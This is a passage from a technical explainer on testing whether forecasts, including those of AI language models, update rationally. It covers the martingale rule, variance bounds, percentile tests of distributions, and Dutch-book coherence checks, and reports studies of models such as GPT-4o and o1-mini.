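| Underreaction (β = 1/2) | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.18 | −0.011 |

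Overreaction makes forecasts drift towards 0.50 because probabilities have more room to move in that direction. Doubling the weight of a favourable report raises the forecast to 0.80 instead of 0.50, while doubling the weight of an unfavourable one only lowers it to 0.02 instead of 0.06.

Different mistakes can produce the same ratio. In simulations with 20 reports per path, forecasters who gave new evidence 15% too much weight had a ratio of 1.16. Forecasters who gave their earlier belief just 5% too little weight had a ratio of 1.14, and at 25% too little it was 2.44. The volunteers' ratio of 1.20 could therefore reflect moderate overreaction to new evidence or slight underweighting of earlier beliefs.

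A calibration test can also miss the mistake of forgetting earlier evidence. Suppose events happen half the time and weekly reports are right 75% of the time. A forecaster who remembers only the latest report says 0.75 or 0.25 every week and is perfectly calibrated. But the uncertainty never falls, however many reports arrive, and every switch between the two forecasts adds 0.25 to movement.

Opposite mistakes can cancel out in the average, as they can in a pooled Nordhaus regression. If a system overreacted as in the table on two thirds of its questions and showed confirmation bias on the rest, its average excess would be about 0.0015, close to a pass. A steady drift in one direction can also cancel out. A system that raised every forecast by 2 points a month would have an excess of +0.012 on a forecast of 0.20 and −0.012 on one of 0.80, which average to zero.

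The remedy is to calculate the statistic separately for groups of forecasts, such as those above and below 0.50 or those on different subjects. Choosing the groups in hindsight, for example by how much uncertainty later fell, would make even a rational forecaster look biased, as with the recession years.

### Weak news and strong news

On average, Betfair's prices moved almost exactly as much as uncertainty fell, but this average combined two opposite errors. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, divided matches in five sports into 24 periods each. Prices moved more than uncertainty fell early in a match, when a single play reveals little about who will win, and less towards the end, when a single play can settle the result.

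Their explanation is that people usually know which way a piece of news points but not how strong it is. People assume it has roughly the usual strength, so they overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news. To test this, the experimenters told 500 people that a computer had randomly picked one of two decks of cards, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. Each participant saw one card and gave the probability that it came from each deck. By changing the mix of suits, the experimenters could make the card almost worthless or nearly conclusive as evidence.

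Participants treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong as it was. They switched from overreaction to underreaction where the right answer was about 64%. The curve fitted to their answers implies they would say 53% when the right answer is 52%, and 83% when it is 90%. Earlier experiments had mostly found underreaction, but those that used a single card or similar signal had never tested evidence so weak that the right answer was below 60%. A second experiment, also with 500 people, changed the odds of each deck being picked and found the same pattern.

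Another 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as they learned whether successive shots went in. A shot in the first quarter changed their estimates about 1.6 times as much as it should have (measured in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), while a shot in the last quarter changed them less than two thirds as much as it should have. The change from overreaction to underreaction came around the third quarter. In Betfair's basketball prices, it came near the end of that quarter.

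Financial markets show the pattern over longer periods. Options on the S&P 500 share index are in effect bets on where the index will stand on a given date, so their prices imply probabilities. Augenblick and colleagues examined options with 955 expiry dates over about 20 years. Until a few weeks before expiry, uncertainty hardly fell from day to day, but the probabilities kept moving up and down. In the last two weeks, the probabilities moved no more than uncertainty fell, and sometimes less.

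The market evidence is less conclusive than the experimental evidence. Nobody can observe how strong each piece of news was, so the researchers used the time left as a stand-in. Prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs, although adjusting for risk changed the options results only slightly. Base-rate neglect would also produce excess movement, so the market data alone can't show that traders misjudge the strength of news.

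### What to expect from forecasts for 2035

Most events in a given month are weak evidence about whether a country will test a nuclear weapon by the end of 2035. A minister's speech or a new satellite image should usually move the forecast by a fraction of a percentage point. People tend to overreact to weak evidence, and if AI systems do the same, their long-range forecasts will move too much.

Small overreactions can add up. Suppose that over several years a hundred minor, independent reports should together raise a forecast from 0.20 to 0.35. A forecaster who gives every report twice its proper weight will end at 0.54, even though no single revision would look unreasonable.

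Other research also points towards overreaction at long lead times. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024), participants given the same information underreacted when judging the present state of affairs but overreacted when revising forecasts of future outcomes. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) presents a model in which limited attention and processing capacity lead to overreaction when the environment is complex and the signals are noisy. Both conditions reasonably describe world politics nine years ahead. Halperin and Mazlish also find that economists overreact in forecasts two or more years ahead.

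These findings may not apply to long-range AI forecasts, however. The experiments showed people one piece of evidence at a time. When Augenblick and colleagues showed several cards at once, participants reacted less than they did to a single card of the same total strength. An AI system that reads fifty articles before each monthly forecast may therefore behave differently from one that updates after every article. People may also ignore very weak news, in which case the forecast would barely move. And the market evidence comes from matches that last hours and options that last months, so it doesn't cover forecasts made years in advance.

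A developer can run this test on the system's own forecasts, separately for each lead time. For distant events, the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction is a safer guide than the ratio. Uncertainty about 2035 may hardly fall during 2027, and dividing by a number close to zero can turn a trivial excess of movement into a large ratio. Random variation in the system's answers can also look like overreaction, especially when there is little real news.

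If real excess movement remains, the forecasts are too extreme on average. Forecasts below 0.50 tend to rise later and those above it tend to fall, so the developer could improve them by moving them partway towards 0.50 now.

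## How should forecasts change as the date comes closer?

Suppose that in January 2027 a developer asks an AI system for the probabilities of 200 events that may happen by the end of 2035, and asks again a year later. If the forecasts are rational, the later ones should be more spread out, because the system has learned something about each event in the meantime. The martingale rule determines how the two sets should be related.

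### Early and late forecasts of the same events

Call an event's early forecast e, its late forecast l and the revision r = l − e. By the martingale rule, the expected revision is zero whatever the early forecast was. The revision is therefore uncorrelated with e, and

Var(l) = Var(e + r) = Var(e) + Var(r).

Since Var(r) can't be negative, the late forecasts vary at least as much as the early ones. The rule also fixes the regression l = a + be. Its slope is

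b = Cov(l, e) / Var(e) = [Var(e) + Cov(r, e)] / Var(e) = 1,

and because the average revision is zero, its intercept a is 0.

For example, say the forecasts start at 0.10 for half the events and at 0.30 for the rest. Over the year, news moves the forecasts of 0.10 to 0 or 0.20, with equal chances. It moves the forecasts of 0.30 as the weapons inspection did, to 0.60 a quarter of the time and to 0.20 otherwise. The early forecasts have a variance of 0.01, the revisions 0.02 and the late forecasts 0.03. The average forecast in each group stays where it started, so the slope is 1.

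In this example, average uncertainty, p(1 − p), falls from 0.15 to 0.13, and the variance of the forecasts rises by the same amount. For yes/no events, the two changes always match if the average forecast stays the same, so requiring late forecasts to vary more is the same as requiring uncertainty to fall on average. The movement test is stricter because it also limits how far the forecasts may move as uncertainty falls.

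A slope below 1 usually means that the early forecasts were too extreme. If the early forecasts were 0.05 and 0.45, and the late forecasts were correct at 0.10 and 0.30, the slope would be 0.20/0.40 = 0.5 and the intercept 0.075. The regression would then correct the early forecast of 0.45 to 0.075 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.30. But random noise in the early forecasts also lowers the slope, and so do late forecasts that are not extreme enough. A slope above 1 suggests that the early forecasts were too close together.

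Following the same events through time requires a year's wait, but it avoids comparing events that may differ in how predictable they are. Comparing today's forecasts for 2027 with today's forecasts for 2035 would not avoid this problem. Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, give the example of American economic growth, which became much steadier around 1984. A forecast made in 1982 for 1983 could therefore have a larger expected error than one made at the same time for 1985, even if both were rational.

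### Bounds with and without outcomes

Patton and Timmermann derive a set of such rules. Many come in pairs, with one rule using the outcome and the other using the latest forecast instead. The substitution works because a rational early forecast is the expected value of both the latest forecast and the outcome.

| Quantity | What rationality requires | Needs outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Rises with lead time | Yes |
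| Mean squared revision from a forecast to the latest one | Rises with the earlier forecast's lead time | No |
| Variance of the forecasts | Falls with lead time | No |
| Covariance of a forecast with the outcome | Falls with lead time | Yes |
| Covariance of a forecast with the latest one | Falls with lead time | No |
| Variance of a revision | At most twice its covariance with the outcome | Yes |
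| Variance of a revision | At most twice its covariance with the latest forecast | No |
| Regression of the outcome on a forecast | Slope 1, intercept 0 | Yes |
| Regression of the latest forecast on an earlier one | Slope 1, intercept 0 | No |

The rule about the variance of a revision is the least obvious. A rational revision is uncorrelated with the rest of the latest forecast, so its covariance with that forecast equals its own variance. Its variance is therefore only half the limit, which is twice the covariance. Random noise increases the variance of the revisions without increasing the covariance, so noisy forecasts exceed the limit only when their revisions contain more noise than news.

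With more than two lead times, a tester can regress the latest forecast on the earliest one and on every revision before the final one. Every slope should be 1. Subtracting the second-to-last forecast from both sides gives a regression of the final revision on the earliest forecast and the earlier revisions, where every slope should be 0. This is an extended version of the Nordhaus test.

Patton and Timmermann prove that the simple regressions and the variance bounds can each detect mistakes that the other misses. Suppose the forecasts of January 2028 move only halfway from the general frequency to the right probability and also contain random noise. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the right probabilities, the two mistakes cancel, and regressing later, correct forecasts on these forecasts gives a slope of 1. But the 2028 forecasts have only half the variance they should. If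 the 2027 forecasts had more variance than that, the forecasts break the variance bound.

A forecaster who applies the same model at every lead time can still break the bounds if the model is wrong. Patton and Timmermann give an example in which a quantity depends on its last two values, with a weight of 0.1 on the latest and 0.8 on the one before, but the forecaster's model uses only the latest. The mean squared revision between an earlier forecast and the one made one period ahead should rise with the earlier forecast's lead time. Instead, it falls from 0.19 times the quantity's variance when the earlier forecast is made two periods ahead to 0.16 times when it is made three periods ahead.

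### How often the tests detect bad forecasts

To check the tests, Patton and Timmermann simulated a series that behaves like quarterly American inflation, with 100 quarters in each sample. The forecaster knew exactly how the series worked and made forecasts at four or eight lead times. They set each test to reject rational forecasts 10% of the time, then added random noise to the forecasts. The noise was either the same size at every lead time or zero at the shortest and larger at longer ones. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 samples in which each outcome-free test rejected rationality, first with four lead times and then with eight.

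| Outcome-free test | Rational forecasts | Equal noise | Growing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the forecasts | 2 / 1 | 6 / 18 | 45 / 100 |
| Mean squared revision | 0 / 4 | 8 / 17 | 0 / 0 |
| Covariance with the latest forecast | 1 / 6 | 8 / 16 | 5 / 14 |
| Variance of a revision against its covariance with the latest forecast | 4 / 0 | 99 / 99 | 73 / 100 |
| Regression on the earliest forecast and all revisions | 11 / 10 | 100 / 100 | 66 / 54 |

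The plain variance test is weak against equal noise because the noise adds the same amount to every variance, which leaves their order unchanged. The regression and the limit on the variance of revisions did much better. But the noise had nearly three times the variance of the right forecasts one quarter ahead, so a test that detects it almost every time may still miss a milder fault.

The regression was more sensitive when it used the latest forecast instead of the outcome. With growing noise and four lead times, it detected the problem in 66% of samples using the latest forecast, but in only about 10% using the outcome, no more often than it would reject rational forecasts. An outcome includes all the surprises that arrive after the last forecast, and these obscure the relation being tested. However, the latest forecast was free of noise in this simulation, whereas an AI system's latest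 forecast for 2035 will also be long-range and have faults of its own.

### Tests of the Federal Reserve's forecasts

Patton and Timmermann then tested the Greenbook, the forecasts the Federal Reserve's staff prepare for its policy meetings. They used 79 quarters from the early 1980s to 2000 and six lead times, from the current quarter to five quarters ahead. When they combined all their tests, they rejected rationality for the forecasts of growth and of two measures of inflation.

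The regression that used the latest forecast in place of actual growth, and so needed no outcomes, rejected the rationality of the growth forecasts (p < 0.001), while the one that used actual growth did not (p = 0.71). Forecasts of the GDP deflator, a broad measure of inflation, varied more at long lead times than at short ones, although rational forecasts should vary less (p = 0.03). But when Patton and Timmermann added ten quarters for which only some of the forecasts were available, the p-value for the deflator result rose to 0.55. The Greenbook forecasts may also not be the staff's best guesses, because central banks often base their forecasts on an assumed path for interest rates.

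In *Comment*, one of the published comments on the paper, Croushore (2012) welcomed tests that need no outcomes, partly because statistical agencies revise economic data for years and economists can't agree on which version to treat as the outcome. But he warned that the results might depend on which years are tested, as they do in tests of inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. He also noted that a major redefinition of the data could make even rational forecasts fail the tests. For an AI system's forecasts, the equivalent would be a change in the rules for resolving a question, which can change a probability without any news about the event.

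Croushore also objected that the tests reveal a problem without showing how to fix it. This is true of the bounds, since a forecaster who learns that a variance is too high still doesn't know which forecasts to change. It is less true of the regression, whose slope and intercept suggest a correction. But he points out that forecasters often find patterns in past errors that don't improve new forecasts.

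Patton and Timmermann's simulated forecaster knew the true process, but real forecasters have to estimate it. *Backtesting Value-at-Risk Using Forecasts for Multiple Horizons*, a more technical comment by Hoogerheide, Ravazzolo and van Dijk (2011), simulates this by fitting a model of the correct form to 1,000 observations and using it to forecast the next 500. The outcome-free regression rejected this model in 11.6% of simulations instead of the intended 5%, because the small errors in the estimates affect all 500 forecasts in the same way and don't average out.

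The remedy is to simulate many data sets from the fitted model, refit the model to each, and see how large the test statistic gets when the model is right. This gives a higher threshold for rejection, which lowered the rejection rate to 4.6%. The corrected test still detected a moderately wrong model in 93% of simulations, compared with about 11% for standard tests that count how often outcomes fall below a predicted limit. A tester can't easily do the same for a language model, because it would mean retraining it on many simulated histories. A slightly significant result for an AI system is therefore weak evidence of irrationality.

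Hoogerheide and colleagues also note that, in their simplest model, the regression gives the same result however badly the forecaster misjudges the variance of the outcome. It tests where the forecasts are centred, but not how wide a range of outcomes they allow for.

### From a single probability to a distribution

The width of the range matters when a question has more than two possible answers. For example, a ministry may ask in which year a country will first test a nuclear weapon, rather than whether it will do so by the end of 2035. The forecast is then a probability distribution over years, with some probability left for "never".

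One simple check is whether the distributions get narrower as the date approaches. For a rational forecaster, the variance of the early distribution equals the expected variance of the late one plus the expected squared revision of the mean. The stated variance should therefore fall on average, although surprising news can raise it in a single case. The slope-1 regression doesn't apply to variances, because it requires the expected late value to equal the early one.

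The wrong test can give a very different result. In 2021 the economist Sebastiano Manzan applied the regression to the variances that professional forecasters stated, and concluded that most of them updated irrationally. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024), in *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters*, repeated the exercise with American and European surveys, and the regression rejected rationality for 70% to 100% of forecasters. When they adapted Patton and Timmermann's bounds to test only whether the variances fell, they rejected rationality for at most 17%. The regression's high rejection rate is not evidence of irrationality, although the bounds tests may have missed real violations because some forecasters had supplied only seven complete years of forecasts.

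### Percentiles of the later forecast in the earlier one

Falling variances are only one feature of a rational sequence of distributions. In *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) propose a test of the whole distribution. For the nuclear question, the test works as follows.

1. The system states a distribution for the year of the first test in January 2027, and a new one in January 2028.
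2. The tester draws a year at random from the new distribution, say 2033.
3. The tester finds the percentile of 2033 in the old distribution. If the old distribution gave 21% to earlier years and 3% to 2033 itself, the tester picks a random number between 21% and 24%.
4. The tester repeats this for each pair of successive forecasts, and checks whether the percentiles are uniform (equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%) and independent of each other.

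The percentiles are uniform for a rational forecaster because the martingale rule applies to the probability of every year. The old distribution is therefore the average of all the new ones that could have replaced it, weighted by how likely each was. Drawing a year from whichever new distribution replaces it is the same as drawing from the old one, and a draw from any distribution is as likely to land in its lowest tenth as in its highest.

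The percentiles are independent because each has the same distribution whatever the earlier forecasts were. Wilkinson and Ferro show that smoothing the forecasts breaks this independence, because after an upward revision the next percentile tends to be above 50%.

The pattern of percentiles can suggest what is wrong with the forecasts. Clustering around 50% suggests that the old distributions were too wide compared with the new ones, and clustering near 0% and 100% suggests that they were too narrow. If most percentiles are high, the forecaster keeps moving the predicted date later.

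However, moving the forecast date later can be rational. Suppose the chance of a first nuclear test is 4% every year until it happens. After each year without a test, the whole distribution shifts one year later, and the percentile always falls above 4%. In the 4% of cases where the test happens that year, the percentile falls below 4%. A tester who dropped the questions that had already resolved would find no percentiles below 4% and wrongly blame the forecaster for the gap.

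### A forecaster who expects too much to happen

Wilkinson and Ferro give an example of an error that the revision test can't detect. The outcome is the sum of independent shocks, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the forecaster observes one shock between consecutive forecasts. The forecaster mistakenly believes each shock has a variance of 4.

The central forecast is the sum of the shocks so far, which is correct. Each revision equals the latest shock, so the revisions average zero, are uncorrelated, and pass the Nordhaus test. But the distributions around the central forecasts are twice as wide as they should be, so the forecaster's 90% ranges will contain the outcome 99.9% of the time. The forecasts also pass the check for falling variances, because the stated variance falls by 4 with each shock.

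With ten shocks still to come, a forecast's stated variance is 10 × 4 = 40. By the next forecast, one shock has arrived and nine remain, so the stated variance is 9 × 4 = 36. A random draw from the later forecast differs from the earlier central forecast by the real shock, with variance 1, plus the random part of the draw, with variance 36. The total variance is 37. On the normal scale, the percentiles therefore have a variance of 37/40, or 0.925, whereas correct percentiles would have a variance of 1.

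That difference is small. The standard error of a variance estimated from n independent normal values is about √(2/n), so the tester would need about 1,400 percentiles for the gap to reach two standard errors. The mistake is easier to detect near the end. When only one shock remains after the later forecast, the variance is (1 + 4)/8 = 0.625, and about 57 percentiles are enough. Detection is harder at long lead times because most of the spread in each draw comes from the later forecast, which contains the same mistake as the earlier one.

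Comparing forecasts that are further apart helps. If the tester pairs the forecast made with ten shocks to come with the one made when a single shock remains, the variance is (9 + 4)/40 = 0.325. The rule for variances given above provides an even simpler check for this particular error. The stated variance falls by 4 from each forecast to the next, so the squared revisions of the central forecast should average 4, but they average only 1. This is the movement test applied to distributions, and ten revisions would usually be enough to detect the error. However, it checks only the variance, while the percentiles can also reveal an error in the shape of a distribution.

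Other errors don't show up at all in the percentiles of successive forecasts. Wilkinson and Ferro construct three forecasts in which the percentiles from the first to the second and from the second to the third are exactly uniform and independent, although the sequence is miscalibrated. The error appears only when the tester skips the middle forecast and compares the third with the first. It therefore seems sensible to test several spacings, such as one month, six months and two years, and to correct for the number of tests. Wilkinson and Ferro also suggest checking whether the percentiles are independent of the earlier forecasts, not just of each other.

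### The part that needs the outcome

Wilkinson and Ferro call a sequence of forecasts calibrated if each one gives the right distribution for the outcome, given all the forecasts up to that point. They prove that a sequence is calibrated exactly when it is a martingale and its last forecast is calibrated against the outcome.

The proof works backwards from the last forecast. Suppose that forecast gives the right distribution. By the martingale rule, the forecast before it is the average of the last forecasts that could follow. By the law of iterated expectations, the average of those right distributions is the right distribution given only the forecasts up to then. Repeating this step shows that every earlier forecast is right too. Conversely, if the whole sequence is calibrated, its last forecast is calibrated by definition, and the sequence is a martingale because, as explained at the start,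 an expectation can't be expected to change.

If the forecasts from 2027 to 2035 form a martingale, good calibration in the final month guarantees good calibration in 2027. A tester in 2029 can check the martingale rule only for the first two years and can't check the last forecast. If the tester later scored a calibrated sequence against the outcome of an unrelated question, only the last percentile would change, and all the earlier ones would still pass.

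## Do forecasts of related events fit together?

Suppose an AI system gives a 60% chance that a country without nuclear weapons today will test one by the end of 2035 and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance that none will. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%. A tester can see this mistake without waiting for the system to revise its forecasts or for the outcome to be known.

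A set of stated probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution agrees with all of them. The degree of incoherence can be measured by treating each probability as a price at which the forecaster would buy or sell a contract that pays 1 if the event happens. In the example, a trader could sell the forecaster both contracts for 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 and would pay out exactly 1 whatever happened. A set of bets that makes a profit in every case is called a Dutch book.

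### Finding the largest guaranteed profit

In 1937, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a theorem showing that stated probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that if a search over all possible bets finds no guaranteed profit, no other coherence check on the same answers can therefore find a fault. Checking events only two at a time can miss inconsistencies. If a forecaster gives each of three countries a 40% chance of being the next to test a nuclear weapon, any two of the probabilities add up to an acceptable 80%, but all three add up to 120%.

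The search is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The tester first lists every outcome that the events can distinguish. For a nuclear test "by 2030" and "by 2035", there are three: a first test by 2030, a first test between 2031 and 2035, and no test by 2035. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ the number of contracts that the trader buys on it (negative if the trader sells). Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The program then chooses the bets that make the trader's worst result as good as possible:

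maximise, over all bets b, the smallest value across outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Without a limit on the total stake, a trader with a Dutch book could make the profit as large as they liked by betting more.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give an example from a model's forecasts of a share's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The wide range consists of the two narrow ones, so its probability should have been 0.7833. The trader buys a third of a contract on each narrow range and sells a third of a contract on the wide one. The payouts cancel whatever the share does, and the trader keeps

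(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833)/3 = 0.0111.

This profit also equals the forecasts' distance from coherence. Raising both narrow probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 would make the three agree, and no smaller set of changes would.

To see why the trader can't do better, suppose that some coherent set of probabilities q differs from the stated probabilities p by at most d on every event. Anyone who believed q would expect the trader to earn Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ), which is at most d because the stakes add up to no more than 1. If the trader earned more than d in every outcome, this expected profit would also be more than d, so the trader can't guarantee more than d. Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, to show that the trader can always guarantee a profit equal to the smallest such d.

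In practice, testers have to keep the sets of events small. Twenty events with no logical links between them can combine in about a million ways. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, notes that checking coherence is NP-complete in general, so no known method stays fast as the set grows. A system that answers thousands of questions about 2035 can therefore pass every check a tester runs and still give incoherent forecasts.

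### The same event with two deadlines

A nuclear test can't be more likely by 2030 than by 2035. If a system forecasts 0.35 for 2030 and 0.30 for 2035, a trader can sell the 2030 contract and buy the 2035 one at those prices. That earns 0.05 immediately, and another 1 if the first test comes between the two deadlines.

Two deadlines in the right order can still conflict with a third answer. Suppose the system says 0.30 for 2030 and 0.50 for 2035. The chance that the first test comes between 2031 and 2035 is then 0.20. If there has been no test by the end of 2030, the chance of one by 2035 is

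(0.50 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.29.

The tester can ask for this conditional probability directly. A system that answers 0.20 may have subtracted 0.30 from 0.50 without dividing by the 0.70 chance of reaching 2031 without a test.

A trader can exploit that answer with a conditional bet, which returns the stake if the condition fails. At a price of 0.20, this one pays 1 if the first test comes between 2031 and 2035 and nothing if there is no test by 2035, but refunds the 0.20 if a test happens by 2030. The trader combines it with two ordinary bets:

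| Bet | Test by 2030 | First test 2031–2035 | No test by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell one "by 2035" contract at 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Buy 0.8 of a "by 2030" contract at 0.30 | +0.56 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Buy one conditional bet at 0.20 | 0 | +0.80 | −0.20 |
| Total | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.06 |

The profit of 0.06 is the gap between the stated 0.50 and the 0.44 that the other two answers imply (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20).

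Comparing deadlines can also reveal assumptions that are coherent but deserve an explanation. Counting from January 2027, a probability of 0.30 by the end of 2030 corresponds to a constant risk of 8.5% a year, while the 0.29 for the next five years corresponds to only 6.5%. A falling rate is reasonable if the forecaster doesn't know how high the risk is, because four years without a test would suggest it is low. A rate that rose sharply in 2031 would need another reason, such as a treaty that expires that year.

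### Testing a future revision today

Conditional questions also make it possible to test a revision before it happens. If A is a nuclear test by 2035 and B is a report next month that inspectors have found weapons work, coherence requires

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B).

This equation is the martingale rule applied before the new information arrives. The forecaster will know next month whether B happened, so P(A given B) is the average forecast to expect then if there is a report of weapons work, and P(A given not B) is the average forecast to expect if there is not. The right-hand side is therefore the expected value of next month's forecast. The forecasts in the earlier inspection example pass this check.

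Suppose instead that a system forecasts 0.30 today and gives the inspectors a 0.25 chance of finding weapons work. It also reports that next month's forecast would be 0.70 if they found it and 0.25 if they didn't. The expected value of next month's forecast is then 0.36, which is 0.06 higher than today's, so either today's forecast or one of the planned ones is wrong. Testing for such a drift with actual revisions would take months and many questions.

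The deadline check is a special case of this rule. If B is a test by 2030, then P(A given B) is 1, and the rule becomes 1 × 0.30 + 0.29 × 0.70 = 0.50. So 0.29 is also the average forecast the system should expect to give in January 2031 if no test has happened by then.

The answers are a system's predictions of how it would update, which may differ from how it does update. A tester can compare the two later. Over many questions where B happened, the average forecast made after B should match the average conditional forecast made in advance. A single mismatch proves little, because other news may have arrived in the same month. The tester should also choose conditions that matter to the question, since a system that gives the same probability with or without B passes automatically.

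### Ten checks on language models

Language models have given incoherent probabilities since they were first tested as forecasters. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4's probabilities for related events broke the rules of probability in much the same ways as people's do. GPT-4's answers also varied when a question was repeated, most so for probabilities in the middle of the range.

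In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned ten rules into automatic checks. They took 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and generated more from news articles. GPT-4o then combined them into related questions, such as whether two events would both happen. Each forecaster answered every question separately.

Their measure of incoherence is again a guaranteed profit, but the trader faces a market maker who changes the price as the trader buys. This limits the profit without a cap on the stake. For an event given probability p and its opposite given probability q, the profit is

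−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

A forecast fails a check if the profit is at least 0.01, which is about what a trader could make from a forecaster who gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The logarithm makes the measure stricter near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but the profit is 0.057, because the 89% implies an 11% chance of the opposite, eleven times the stated 1%. This strictness is useful for rare catastrophes, where such ratios matter more than percentage points.

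The table shows how often o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, failed each check on platform and news questions. It also gives GPT-4o's failure rates on a separate set of questions about events up to 2028. The last column gives the correlation across forecasters between the profit and the Brier score. A positive number means that less coherent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

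| What coherence requires | o1-mini failures (platform / news) | GPT-4o failures (2028) | Correlation with Brier score (platform / news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% / 52% | 49% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| Paraphrase: same probability when reworded | 56% / 53% | 37% | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| Consequence: P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% / 18% | 7% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% / 57% | 46% | 0.20 / 0.02 |
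| P(A and B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24% / 23% | 23% | 0.68 / 0.54 |
| P(A or B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 48% / 48% | 36% | 0.14 / −0.24 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 60% / 63% | 58% | 0.20 / 0.63 |
| Conditional: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% / 66% | 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |
| The conditional rule with three events | 30% / 54% | 65% | 0.78 / 0.75 |
| Expected evidence: the martingale rule asked in advance | 47% / 45% | 35% | 0.20 / −0.11 |

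Some of these failures probably have little to do with logic. o1-mini failed the paraphrase check, which only rewords the question, about as often as the negation check. Random variation alone could produce rates like these. If answers near 50% vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, almost half of all negation checks will fail even if the answers are coherent on average. Asking each question several times and averaging the answers would show how much incoherence remains without the noise.

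### Questions about events up to 2028

The 2028 questions come from a benchmark that Paleka and colleagues built for long-range forecasts. GPT-4o wrote 900 questions, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union before 2028. The team turned them into 3,000 checks, 300 of each kind. Training a model on the questions would not reveal the outcomes, because there were none yet. But a developer could train a model to pass the checks, so the team suggests that a future version keep some questions secret.

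GPT-4o, the only forecaster tested on the benchmark, broke the consequence rule 7% of the time but failed both conditional checks about two thirds of the time. The deadline rule is an instance of the consequence rule, so a model may order its deadline forecasts correctly and still give conditional forecasts that don't fit them. This is a good reason to ask for the conditional probability as well.

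Training a model for accuracy can also make its forecasts more coherent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 54,000 past questions and rewarded it for accurate forecasts. The average profit available from its inconsistencies on the benchmark's checks fell from 0.031 to 0.026 (GPT-4o's was 0.029). That average hides uneven results across the ten checks. Violations of the consequence rule fell by 67% and those of the three-event conditional rule by only 3%, while performance on negation, the simplest check, got 46% worse.

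### Fifteen models and one stock market

GPT-4o and o1-mini are old models, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and collected 365,100 answers. They gave each model a share's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 events on the next trading day, each in a separate conversation. The events were all the combinations of four ranges of returns, so the linear program could check every coherence requirement on the 14 answers.

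The models' incoherence differed by a factor of about 100. The profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts averaged 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy differed much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two measures.

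Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts were less coherent when questions linked two shares or two days. Adding questions can't lower the largest guaranteed profit, so they also compared sets with the same number of questions but different logical links. The profit was higher for the more closely linked sets, by 0.001 for two shares and 0.002 for two days. These increases are large compared with the model's usual profit of 0.002.

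Irrelevant remarks had an even larger effect. The researchers added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, such as that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes made the forecasts less coherent. The worst were "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Such remarks could raise the profit about tenfold. One likely reason is that every question came with the same note. A note that pulls every answer towards 70% pulls the probabilities of an event and its opposite towards a total of 140%.

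Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its forecasts more coherent, but giving it a news headline about the company made them less so. This matters for AI forecasters that search the news before each answer, because they may find different articles for two related questions.

The researchers also asked about a single day's return 2, 5 and 10 years ahead. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, more than three times the next-day average, but they did not increase between 2 and 10 years. The long-range questions also had more complicated wording, since the model had to assume that the company would still be listed. This wording may explain the difference better than the distance in time does. A single day's return is also much simpler to forecast than a country's decision to build a nuclear weapon.

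### Separate conversations or a single one

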